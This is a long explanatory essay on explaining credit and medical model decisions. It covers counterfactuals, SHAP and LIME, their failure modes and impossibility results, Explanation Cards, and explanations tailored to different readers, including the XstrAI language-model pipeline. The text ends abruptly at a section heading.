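An applicant who was refused a loan may care less about how much each input contributed to their score than about what would have got them the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling them the latter. In its example, the bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one if their income had been £45,000. The aim is to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, without having to learn how the model works.

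To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for the smallest change to the application that produces the desired result:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The real application is $x$, the altered one is $x'$, and $y'$ is the score the applicant needs. The first term is large when the altered application misses that score, and the second, $d$, grows with the distance between the two applications. The program increases $\lambda$, the weight on the first term, until it finds an altered application whose score is close enough to $y'$.

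The difficult part is deciding what counts as a small change, because a pound of income and a year of employment have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which is how far a typical person is from the median, and adding up the results:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

This makes a change count for less if people vary a lot in that feature. It also tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features and are therefore easier to explain.

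"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" shows how much the distance measure matters when searching for the smallest change in the inputs that would alter a prediction. Its example is a small neural network that predicted American law students' grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. With ordinary squared distance, the search proposed a grade average of -1.6 for a student who had 3.7. Grade averages cover a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a change of 5.3 points counted as small. Scaling each feature by how much it varied removed the absurd values.

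For Model A, raising income alone gives 0.50 and raising savings alone gives 0.40, both below 0.55. The only counterfactual, and therefore the nearest, is to raise both.

This counterfactual depends on the bank's threshold because it explains the decision, whereas SHAP values explain the score behind it. If the bank lowered the threshold to 0.50, the applicant's SHAP values would stay the same, but a high income would now be enough for approval.

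A larger model usually has many routes to approval. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes an applicant who could qualify either by earning 5,000 dollars more or by staying in their job six more months. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant might as well wait, but someone who needs the money now and can find a better-paid job would prefer to hear about income. A formula based on how much people vary can't tell these applicants apart. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, which at least lets the applicant choose.

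Auditors can also use counterfactuals. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race had no effect, because it describes only one way to get a different result. Wachter and colleagues think that large-scale statistical analysis is a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

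### One refusal as a chart, a list and a sentence

A data scientist on the validation team would probably look at the SHAP values as a waterfall chart. SHAP's *waterfall plot*, a page from the software's documentation, explains that the chart starts from the average output at the bottom, and each row above it moves the value up or down until it reaches the prediction. For the applicant, the chart would contain these steps:

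| Step | Change | Value so far |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | | 0.500 |
| Low savings | -0.125 | 0.375 |
| Low income | -0.175 | 0.200 |

The chart does not show the approval threshold or the interaction, which SHAP has averaged away. The 0.375 in the middle is a score that no applicant to Model A could receive. A data scientist who knows this can check the model, but other readers may not know what to check. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) gave SHAP and contrastive explanations of credit decisions to a small group of legal experts, who found them hard to understand and lacking in information.

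The loan officer might get a ranked list instead:

1. Low income
2. Low savings

The officer can quickly check the list against the file, and may know that the applicant has just had a pay rise. But the list no longer shows how much each reason contributed. Income accounts for 58% of the gap from the average and savings for 42%, and the list would look the same if the split were 99 to 1. It also omits who the bank compared the applicant with.

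American lenders already have to give refused applicants their principal reasons. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. They can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed.

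Ranking factors by their Shapley shares can leave out one the applicant would want to know about. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to a risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint effect into 2 points for each factor, so a list of the top two reasons would name the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would remove all 4 points. If the bank had the wrong figure for the applicant's credit use, the list would give them no reason to check it.

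Real lenders also group related features before ranking them, which loses more detail. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of credit cards and similar accounts, where a large share for the whole group doesn't show whether the applicant's balance was too high or their limit too low.

The applicant gets the explanation as a sentence, which an employee or a language model can write. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), a language model writes it from the three largest SHAP values. A direct translation of the list would be: "We refused your application mainly because your income is low, and also because your savings are low."

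This is all true, but the applicant could easily conclude that a higher income would be enough. It wouldn't, because they would score 0.50. The exact SHAP values would not have helped either, since removing income's share of -0.175 suggests a score of 0.375 instead of 0.50. To find the actual score, the bank has to run the model on the altered application, as it does for a counterfactual. It could then write: "We would have approved your application if your income and savings had both been high. Raising only one of them would not have been enough."

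This version is more useful to someone who plans to apply again, although it leaves out that income mattered more. Barocas and colleagues point out that principal reasons list what the lender held against an applicant, including things the applicant can't change, while counterfactuals show how to get a different result. A bank could include both if it has room for two sentences.

A real letter would also have to say how much income counts as high and how long the advice holds. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old whose bank tells her to raise her account balance from 4,000 to 14,000 dollars. She plans to earn an extra 5,000 dollars a year and save it for two years. Her plan assumes that the bank will still approve her at 34 with a higher income, and that a balance above 14,000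 dollars would also qualify. With a complex model, any of these assumptions could be false.

Günther and colleagues propose that the bank work out where the advice stops being valid and tell the applicant. Their sample letter, based on German credit data, advises someone to build up savings of 100 marks. It adds that any larger amount will also do, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account.

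## When does a post-hoc explanation mislead?

A correctly calculated explanation can still give the reader a false idea of the model. Suppose the bank replaces Model A with Model B, another invented model with the same two features and approval threshold of 0.55.

| Income | Savings | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.20, refused | 0.20, refused |
| Low | High | 0.40, refused | 0.60, approved |
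| High | Low | 0.50, refused | 0.70, approved |
| High | High | 0.90, approved | 0.50, refused |

Both models have an average score of 0.50 and give the applicant with low income and low savings a score of 0.20. SHAP also gives the same explanation for this applicant under both models. Under Model B, someone who learns about the low income first lowers their guess from 0.50 to 0.40, and then to 0.20 when they learn about the savings. Someone who learns about the savings first lowers their guess from 0.50 to 0.45, and then to 0.20. Averaging over the two orders gives income a share of -0.175 and savings a share of -0.125, the same as under Model A.

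However, the applicant needs to do different things under each model. To get the loan, they must raise both income and savings under Model A, but only one of them under Model B. The bank would still draw the same waterfall chart for both models and write the same sentence about low income and low savings. An applicant who responded by raising both would get the loan under Model A but be refused again under Model B.

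### What the explanation leaves open

From the SHAP values, the applicant could work out that high income alone would score 0.10 higher than high savings alone, but not whether either would be enough or whether having both would help. If someone with only high savings scores *s*, every model that gives this applicant a score of 0.20 and these two SHAP values must give *s* + 0.10 to someone with only high income and 1.70 - 2*s* to someone with both. Model A has *s* = 0.40, and Model B has *s* = 0.60.

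LIME does not solve the problem. With the same weights as before, its surrogate for Model B starts at 0.27 and adds 0.30 for high income and 0.20 for high savings. This puts someone with both at 0.77, well above the threshold, but Model B gives them 0.50. In both LIME and SHAP, the two features count against the applicant and income counts more, so comparing the two explanations would not alert an analyst. The surrogate's poor fit would, but only if the analyst measured it separately.

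Counterfactuals have a different weakness, which is that each describes only one alternative application and the reader has to guess about the others. Under Model B the bank could truthfully write, "We would have approved your application if your income had been high." This holds only if the applicant's savings stay low, and someone who finds a better-paid job will probably save more.

No sensible bank would choose Model B, and a bank's validation team could find the fault by looking at four scores. But nobody can list every combination of 20 features, and an applicant who sees only the explanation cannot rule out such behaviour.

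### When an explanation is informative

How much can a reader safely conclude from an explanation of a complex model? Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this into a mathematical question. Imagine a list of all the models the bank might be using, given what the reader already knows (for instance, that the model is a decision tree). The applicant's score eliminates every model that would have scored them differently. The explanation then eliminates every model that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models can no longer produce all the patterns of predictions for other people that were possible before:

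$$\Pr_{S}\left(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\right) > 0$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ is the list after the reader learns the score, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ is the shorter list after the reader sees the explanation. The notation $|_S$ restricts each list to the predictions it allows for a random sample $S$ of people.

SHAP passes this test for a reader who knows that the model has only four possible inputs, because the 0.10 gap rules out some patterns. It fails for decision trees of unlimited depth. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average score and on the model's scores for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put any finite group of other people into compartments so small that no case inside them shares a value with the applicant, and then give those people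 any scores without changing the applicant's SHAP values. A tree with at most six splits on any path has at most 64 compartments and cannot do this for everybody, so SHAP becomes informative again for a reader who knows that limit.

An explanation can therefore mislead even without the interactions between features that caused the problem in Model B. Günther and colleagues prove the same negative result for models that add up a separate effect for each feature, if those effects can be arbitrarily jagged. They also show that collecting more explanations does not help, as long as the number is finite.

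How much a counterfactual explanation tells an applicant depends on how the software finds it. If the software is guaranteed to find the closest application that would succeed, the applicant learns that every closer one would fail, which is informative however complex the model is. But practical programs search by trial and error and return a close application that may not be the closest. The applicant then learns that this one application would succeed, but can't be certain about similar ones.

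These theorems set a demanding standard, because the reader must be able to rule out patterns with certainty. A model trained on real loans is unlikely to be as contrived as those in the proofs, and a validation team that has tested it can reasonably treat an explanation as a clue. Günther and colleagues accept this use for finding bugs and exploring data. The applicant is in a weaker position, since they have done no tests and may spend two years acting on the letter. The standard is also very low in another respect. An explanation counts as informative if it rules out anything at all, even in a tiny region, so it can be informative and still be useless.

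### Reading advice into an attribution

An applicant who sees a negative number beside income will probably conclude that earning more would raise their score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies whether attributions support this kind of conclusion. Its theorems cover methods with two properties: the attributions add up to the gap between the score and a baseline, and when the model only adds up separate feature effects, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case.

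For any such method, and for models as flexible as a moderately sized neural network, a model can behave in any way near the applicant and still receive any attribution. The proof constructs pairs of models much like A and B. One might reward a higher income and the other penalise it, with the same attribution for both. A rule for telling them apart from the attribution alone therefore satisfies

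$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If the question is whether raising income would lower the score, sensitivity is the chance that the rule answers "yes" when that is correct, and specificity is the chance that it answers "no" when that is correct. Both are worst-case figures over all the models being considered. A coin toss achieves 50% on each, and the inequality means no rule can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

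The trouble arises because SHAP's attributions must add up to the whole gap between the applicant and the average. SHAP therefore has to draw on how the model treats people quite unlike the applicant, which may have little to do with the effect of a pay rise. Bilodeau and colleagues also warn that an attribution of zero doesn't show that a feature has no effect. They point to a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule made no difference to patient survival results.

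A worst-case theorem does not show whether ordinary models cause such trouble, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of which concerned credit approval. For 20 cases per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether attributions could have predicted the direction of the change, or predicted whether the feature mattered much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not reliably, and no method did well on images. The experiments did not include the tree-based models that many lenders use, so SHAP might do better or worse on those models.

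Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. In their example, an analyst wants to know whether small changes to ten features would move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. At the speed Ribeiro and colleagues reported for LIME on a 2016 laptop, this would take around 12 seconds. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so the method suits narrow questions. It also requires access to the model, which the bank has and the applicant doesn't.

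### Different methods, different answers

Someone who distrusts one explanation may ask for another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, mostly about LIME, SHAP and gradient methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists were concerned when the methods gave different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the result. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The interviewees did not expect the numbers to match, because the methods measure different things.

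Krishna and colleagues measured how much six explanation methods disagreed on four datasets. The methods disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 features, than on reoffending data, which has seven. The researchers suggest that this is because a longer list of features can differ in more ways. The methods also disagreed at least as much on a neural network as on a simple weighted sum of the features, so they may be least consistent on the models that most need explaining.

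In a further study, they showed practitioners pairs of explanations of the same prediction and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. SHAP was the most popular choice, but that is poor evidence that it suits questions about what an applicant should change, given its results in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments.

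Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, applied SHAP and LIME to a model trained on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. The two methods agreed more about which features matter than about their order. Their top-ten lists shared eight features, though two random lists of ten from the 17 inputs would share about six. Their rankings were only moderately similar, and that similarity could have been due to chance.

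They also had a small language model turn the combined results into a short text for each applicant. In one case they checked, the text listed three factors as raising the risk when the attributions showed them lowering it, even though the prompt had given the correct directions. One case from a model far smaller than today's best doesn't show how common such errors are, but it does show that a bank needs to check the finished text against the numbers.

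Two methods may disagree because they compare the applicant with different people, so disagreement does not always mean that one is wrong. *XALIGN* (2026) therefore displays the results of several methods side by side. On German credit data, LIME and two ways of calculating SHAP agreed about the strongest factors, such as having less than 100 marks in savings, but only partly about age. *XALIGN* sensibly recommends presenting such a partial agreement as uncertain. Full agreement deserves less trust, because LIME and SHAP also agree about Model B.

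### Small changes, large effects

Explanations can also change for reasons that seem irrelevant to the applicant. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives the example of a 22-year-old in American census data whose age had a noticeable SHAP value. When the researchers replaced exact ages with age ranges, 22 no longer stood out and the value became negligible. A bank could make the same change for convenience, without intending to hide the role of age, and age would drop off the applicant's list of reasons.

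LIME has another source of instability. It uses randomly altered copies of the application, so two runs on the same case can differ. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results varied between 2.5 and 4.6 times as much as SHAP's for the same case. Grouping ages into ranges seemed to affect LIME less than SHAP, but the random variation may have hidden the effect.

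A ranking of features by importance can mislead after retraining when some features are closely correlated. Suppose income and savings are so closely correlated that a bank's model can predict equally well from either. If the bank trains the model twice, one version may rely mostly on income and the other mostly on savings, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about at least one version. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no method can rank all the features in such a case and be both faithful to each version and stable across them, and the proof has been checked by computer. The bank could avoid the contradiction by reporting the two features as tied.

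All of these problems can arise when everybody is honest, and a provider who wants to mislead people can also manipulate explanations deliberately.

### Can an explanation show that the decision was wrong?

Some refused applicants think they already qualify, so they don't want advice on how to do so. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual explanation methods give these applicants very little help.

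People use explanations to spot a model's mistakes, but Freiesleben and colleagues show that a mistake found this way does not prove that a particular decision was wrong. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. That seems backwards, so the applicant concludes that the model is faulty and that the bank should reverse the refusal. Even if the applicant's intuition is right, it proves only that the model makes an error somewhere near their case. Almost every model makes errors somewhere, and the decision about this applicant may still be correct.

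Model B, for example, refuses people with both high income and high savings but approves people with only one of the two, which is very hard to defend. The people with both have the strongest grievance, since refusing someone with neither may be perfectly sound.

Intuitions can also be wrong. A bank has a good reason to treat two almost identical applicants differently if one is 17 and the other is 18.

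Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would give the bank a reason to reverse its decision by its own standards:

- *Other models disagree.* Suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models that differ only in arbitrary choices, and 30 of them approve the applicant. Whether the right answer is approval or refusal, at least 30 of the models get it wrong. The refusal then depends partly on which model the bank happened to pick.
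- *The bank has the wrong facts.* If the applicant can show that their income is higher than the bank's records state, and the model approves them with the correct figure, the bank can hardly defend the refusal. To find this out, the applicant needs to see their data and try other values in the model.
- *The model lacks an important fact.* An applicant may have a signed contract for a better job that the model has no way to take into account.

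Each of these would require the bank to train extra models, let applicants query its system, or pay staff to review new evidence. The proposal also assumes that the bank and the applicant both want an accurate decision, and it does not address complaints that an accurate model is unfair.

The argument may slightly understate the value of counterfactuals. If a refusal letter states the income the bank relied on, an applicant who earns more can see the mistake at once. However, the applicant needs only the recorded figure to see this, and the bank could list its recorded figures without suggesting a change. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) is more hopeful about counterfactuals, but it too concludes that they work better for this purpose with extra procedural support.

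### Explanation Cards

Explanation Cards, the source of the sample letter about saving 100 marks, show the reader how far an explanation extends. In their paper on the cards, Günther and colleagues identify three assumptions that people make about a counterfactual. The 32-year-old who planned to save 10,000 dollars relied on the first two:

- *Monotonicity*: going further in the same direction does no harm.
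- *Stability of the counterfactual*: the advice still works if other details, such as age, change in the meantime.
- *Stability around the input*: the same change works for similar people. Others in their early thirties with about the same salary and a low balance would also get the loan if they added 10,000 dollars.

Under Model B, the advice to raise income fails as soon as savings also rise. It violates monotonicity in savings and is not stable.

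Günther and colleagues connect these assumptions to their earlier theory. A counterfactual is informative about a complex model if it has either kind of stability, and uninformative if it has neither. Monotonicity alone does not make it informative, because it settles the outcome only along a single line of possible applications, and practically no real applicant falls exactly on that line. Even when a counterfactual is stable, the stable region could be too small to be useful, so the card has to describe its size.

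Besides the advice about savings, the loan card therefore says that the applicant's housing and any other loans make no difference, but that a new job or another dependant might. It also says that similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 marks saved, are refused for the same reason and get the same advice.

This card's model is a single decision tree, so the limits are easy to find. Each test on the path to approval sets a limit on one feature, and together these limits define the stable region. In a model with hundreds of trees, the region where every tree's output stays the same could be tiny.

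A card might be most useful to the bank itself. Model B's card would have to read, "We would have approved your application if your income had been high, as long as your savings stayed low." Anyone at the bank who read this before it was sent would want to know what was wrong with the model.

### A card for a doctor

The card for SHAP is more technical. It is written for a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's prediction of heart disease. The patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is -0.22. The doctor may assume other patients of about 43 have similar values. If a chart shows higher SHAP values for age among older patients, the doctor may also assume this patient's predicted risk would rise with age.

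Both assumptions can fail. In one model, patients of nearly the same age had SHAP values with opposite signs. In another, the values rose steadily with age, but the predicted risk fell when Günther and colleagues raised one patient's age and kept everything else fixed. A change in age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, which a chart of the SHAP values for age doesn't show.

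To make the card, a program finds the 50 patients most similar to this one and plots their SHAP values for each feature. It then varies each patient's age, reruns the model, and draws two dotted lines that enclose all the resulting changes in the predictions. If the lines are close together, the chart is a fair guide to how age affects predictions for such patients. If they are far apart, the doctor should not use the chart that way.

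A theorem also supports this. If each feature's SHAP value depends almost entirely on that feature within the region, the model is close to a sum of separate effects there. The guarantee weakens quickly as features are added. With 20 features whose SHAP values each stray by about 0.01, the theorem allows a typical error of up to 0.20 in the score. The dotted lines give a more direct check, but they cover only the 50 patients the program tried, not every patient who might fall in the region.

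### What the cards leave unsolved

A card does not make the model any simpler, so when the stable region is tiny or the dotted lines are far apart, it can only warn the reader that the explanation is of little use. The bank would then need a different explanation, or perhaps a model that people can read directly. A card also describes the model as it is now, so the applicant may save for two years and find that the bank has retrained the model. The provider writes the card, so an applicant who doesn't trust the bank has little more reason to trust its account of the explanation's limits. Even a perfect card for a counterfactual doesn't show whether the refusal was right.

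No standard card suits every case, so someone has to design one for each method, use and type of reader. The two examples cover only tabular data. For images, Angie Boggust and colleagues had already proposed saliency cards in 2023. These describe and compare the methods that produce saliency maps. Günther and colleagues see saliency cards as closely related to their own cards, but their own are meant for non-experts.

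They have not yet tested whether such people understand the cards, and leave user studies to future work. Testing is worthwhile because each added condition gives the applicant one more thing to misread. They do cite a 2024 study in which people found counterfactuals easier to understand when these covered a range of values. This is encouraging for the loan card, but it doesn't show that a doctor would read the dotted lines correctly.

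## What does each kind of reader need from an explanation?

The card about savings and the card about heart disease look very different because their designers made each for one kind of reader. A bank has many kinds of reader and has to sort them before it can write for them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a research manifesto, gives an example from business, where a manager may care about an AI system's effect on profit, an engineer about whether it works as designed, and a financial officer about cash flow. The manifesto also says that too little research deals with fitting explanations to such readers. Existing research sorts them by role, knowledge, or the question they ask.

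### Sorting by role

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines six roles. Creators build or own the system. Operators feed it data and receive its output, and executors make decisions based on that output. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, and data-subjects are the people whose records trained the model. Examiners audit or investigate the system.

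In their loan application example, the employee who talks to the applicant is only an operator, because more senior staff have already decided what the bank does with each score. An employee who only passes on the result mainly needs something accurate to tell the applicant, while a loan officer who can overrule the model needs to know the model's reasons, to compare them with the applicant's file.

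The roles also include people a bank could easily forget. Past borrowers are data-subjects, and they may want to know what would happen if they asked the bank to delete their records. A neural network would not change until the bank retrained it. An examiner looking into an old refusal needs the explanation the applicant received at the time, so the bank has to store it or be able to reproduce it exactly.

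Readers in different roles can also have conflicting goals. The applicant wants to know how to get a better score, and the lender may worry that an applicant who knows this will manipulate the score.

### Sorting by knowledge

Roles don't settle how much a person understands. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, divide people into model builders, breakers (who test the model) and consumers, but "consumer" could describe both a doctor and a patient. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, therefore rate each group separately on its knowledge of the domain and of the technology:

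| Group | Examples | Domain knowledge | Technical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Researchers, engineers | Low | High |
| Operators | Doctors, bankers | High | Low |
| Validators | Auditors, compliance officers | Medium | Medium |
| Subjects | Patients, customers | Low | Low |

A bank that ranks readers on a single scale from novice to expert might give its loan officers the same simple text as its customers. The officers would easily understand the lending terms but might still misread a SHAP chart.

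In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to ranking people from novice to expert. They distinguish three kinds of knowledge: formal knowledge from textbooks and courses, instrumental knowledge of how to use tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each kind can concern machine learning, the domain, or the wider setting, such as a history of banks refusing to lend in certain neighbourhoods.

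The applicant scores low on both of Dhar and colleagues' scales, but knows more than anyone at the bank about their own finances. If the letter mentions a missed payment in March, they may remember that the bank's website was down that day, but they can't use what they know if it only mentions "payment history". Suresh and colleagues also separate what people know from what they need, because some needs hardly depend on expertise. For example, almost everyone involved wants to know whether they can trust the model and whether it is biased.

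### Sorting by question

The same person may need different things at different times, so Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, sort questions instead of people. They drew up a question bank with nine types of question and discussed it with 20 designers of AI products at IBM. The table applies the question bank to the loan, using the documents and methods from earlier sections as answers.

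| Type | Example | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What data did the bank train the model on? | Model card or datasheet |
| Output | What does this score mean, and how should I use it? | Model card |
| Performance | How often is the model wrong? | Model card |
| How | What does the model look for in general? | Global explanation |
| Why | Why did this applicant get a low score? | SHAP or LIME |
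| Why not | Why didn't the model approve them, as it did last year? | Comparison with an approved application |
| What if | What would the score be with more savings? | Rerunning the model |
| How to be that | What would have led to approval? | Counterfactual |
| How to still be this | What could change without affecting the decision? | A rule that holds near this case |

According to the designers, users of every product asked why the AI had produced a particular output, usually when it surprised them. They often needed the answer to decide what to do next. A supply chain manager can do nothing about a delivery delayed by the weather, but might be able to fix a smaller problem with a phone call. The designers repeatedly ranked performance last, partly because people without a background in AI struggle to interpret an accuracy figure.

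Counterfactual questions also ranked low and made up only three of the 170 user questions the researchers collected. This is weak evidence about loan applicants, since the study concentrated on tools for analysis and decision support. Someone the bank has just refused has a much stronger reason than users of those tools to ask what would have changed the result. The study also relied on designers from one company to report what users ask. Some of the questions they reported, such as what a technical term means or how the system will change over time, didn't fit any of the nine types.

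*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) turns the question bank into a procedure in which a team first collects its users' questions and then picks methods that can answer them. The procedure would accommodate a loan officer who asks about the training data when the system is new but a month later only wants to know why one score looks odd.

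### What professionals wanted

In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) describe interviews with 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Only about half showed any interest in receiving explanations, though the researchers had expected all of them to want more and better ones. Some interviewees were content to trust a system that had worked well for them, or an engineer they knew.

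Nearly all the interviewees had held more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same thing. End users and policy analysts, for example, might both need to know about unusual cases in which the system was likely to fail. More people asked about the data than about the model's inner workings. Many preferred to try different inputs and see what happened. Several had learned most by talking to the developers, and one had found YouTube more helpful than any official explanation.

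Interviewees spoke more often about other people's need to understand the system than about their own. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that engineers and managers use explanations to justify a system's outputs to customers and others. The loan officer also has to justify outputs to the applicant, and an explanation that satisfies the officer may still be hard to repeat to the applicant.

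Hoffman and colleagues turned the interviews into a "Stakeholder Playbook" for developers. For each role, it lists what people want explained, what to be careful about, and whom they need to be able to reach. It also suggests giving users a link for sending questions to the developers. The Playbook offers good advice for a bank's own staff, but it is a poor guide to what a refused applicant wants, because the interviewees all had postgraduate degrees and experience with AI systems.

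*On Two XAI Cultures* (2021), a case study of non-technical explanations in a working AI system, argues that experts and non-experts disagree about when something counts as explained. It describes two cultures with different expectations, goals and forms of explanation, and notes that non-experts can't follow much of what researchers produce, even though they are the main audience in practice. According to *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025), Biecek and Samek make a similar distinction based on purpose. Their "RED" explanations help people explore and debug models, and their "BLUE" explanations address trust, law and ethics. For example, a validation team might consider a refusal explained once it has the SHAP values, while the applicant might still want to know whether the refusal was fair.

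### Detail on request

A bank can serve several readers from the same evidence by showing a short explanation first and letting them open more detail, which designers call progressive disclosure. SAP's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, design guidance from the German business software company, sets out four levels. Level 0 has no explanation. Level 1 labels an output as coming from AI. Selecting the label opens Level 2, which gives the main reasons in at most three short sentences and usually names three to five factors. Level 3 is a full page or separate application with supporting data, performance figures and audit information.

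This way, the bank doesn't have to guess how much each person wants to know. It suits both the interviewees who wanted no explanation and those who wanted a detailed one. But the short version has to be correct on its own, because some people will read no further. For an applicant to Model A, the first screen would have to include the warning that raising only income or only savings won't be enough.

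SAP recommends letting users decide how much of an explanation to open, but advises against giving ordinary business users access to Level 3, saying they rarely need it. It makes an exception for high-risk cases, where any user might need to go directly to that level. A loan refusal seems to qualify, but the applicant can't log in to the bank's software. The guidance includes no experimental evidence that people open the right level or understand it.

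### XstrAI: one record, three versions

The bank could instead have a language model rewrite the evidence for each reader. Bello and colleagues use language models this way in their framework, which starts with a technical explanation and ends with a plain-language version for the public. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents XstrAI, the most thoroughly tested system of this kind so far. It writes separate explanations of a medical prediction for a patient, a clinician and a data scientist.

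XstrAI starts from a fixed record of the case. The record contains the prediction, the patient's data, the SHAP values and a list of things the text must not claim. (The researchers call it an ExplanationCard, but it is an input for software and has nothing to do with the Explanation Cards described earlier.) All three versions draw on the same evidence, and three AI agents produce each of them:

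1. The Framer plans the text, including the order of the factors, the tone and any warnings.
2. The Narrator writes it from the record and the plan.
3. The Reviewer checks it against the record. It looks for invented facts, wrong directions or sizes of effects, claims about causes or diagnosis, medical advice, and language that doesn't suit the reader.

If the Reviewer rejects a text, it sends the work back to the Framer, the Narrator or both, up to two times.

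In one stroke case, the patient's text listed the most important factors under a heading about why the model had predicted a stroke, but two of them, high blood pressure and gender, had lowered the predicted risk. The Reviewer gave the text two points out of five and told the Narrator to separate the factors that raised the risk from those that lowered it. Pratama and Tseng found the same kind of mistake in a text about a loan, where no reviewer caught it.

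### How well it worked

Musicco and colleagues trained one model to predict diabetes and another to predict strokes, using public datasets of 768 and 5,110 patients. The models were right in 68% and 77% of test cases. The researchers then compared XstrAI's three versions with 11 alternatives:

- two generic texts, each from a single prompt to a different language model
- six texts from "role prompts", for which the same two models were simply told to write for one of the three audiences
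- two generic texts that a second model reviewed, one of them with an extra rule-based check
- one from Explingo, an earlier system that gives everyone the same short text of about 38 words.

Three other language models ranked all 14 texts for each audience in 208 cases. They ranked XstrAI first for patients and clinicians, with about an 85% chance of beating the runner-up for each audience. It came third for data scientists, behind both role prompts. Data scientists want all the numbers, rankings and directions, which a single detailed prompt can provide.

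The result for clinicians is less convincing than it looks. The judges agreed much less about clinicians than about the other audiences, and a generic text came second, ahead of both role prompts written for clinicians. Telling a language model who the reader is may therefore do little good, or even some harm.

The researchers also surveyed five people from each audience, with lay people standing in for patients. Each read six of XstrAI's texts and rated them from 1 to 5:

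| | Patients | Data scientists | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Clear | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Useful | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Increased trust | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Too much effort | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Clinicians liked the texts best, while lay readers understood them but found them less useful. Each group had five people, so one unusual reader could noticeably shift an average. Participants didn't read any of the alternatives, so the survey can't show whether XstrAI is better than a simple prompt.

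The evidence for that comes from the language models' rankings and from automatic measurements of the texts. One measurement compared each text with medical papers, machine learning papers and health articles for the public, to check whether it most resembled the writing for its intended audience. XstrAI's texts matched their intended audience in 89% of stroke cases and 83% of diabetes cases, compared with 35% to 44% for the role prompts. They also generally repeated themselves less and used a more varied vocabulary. These results concern how the texts are written, and a text can be written in a suitable style for patients without informing them well.

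### When simplifying changes the content

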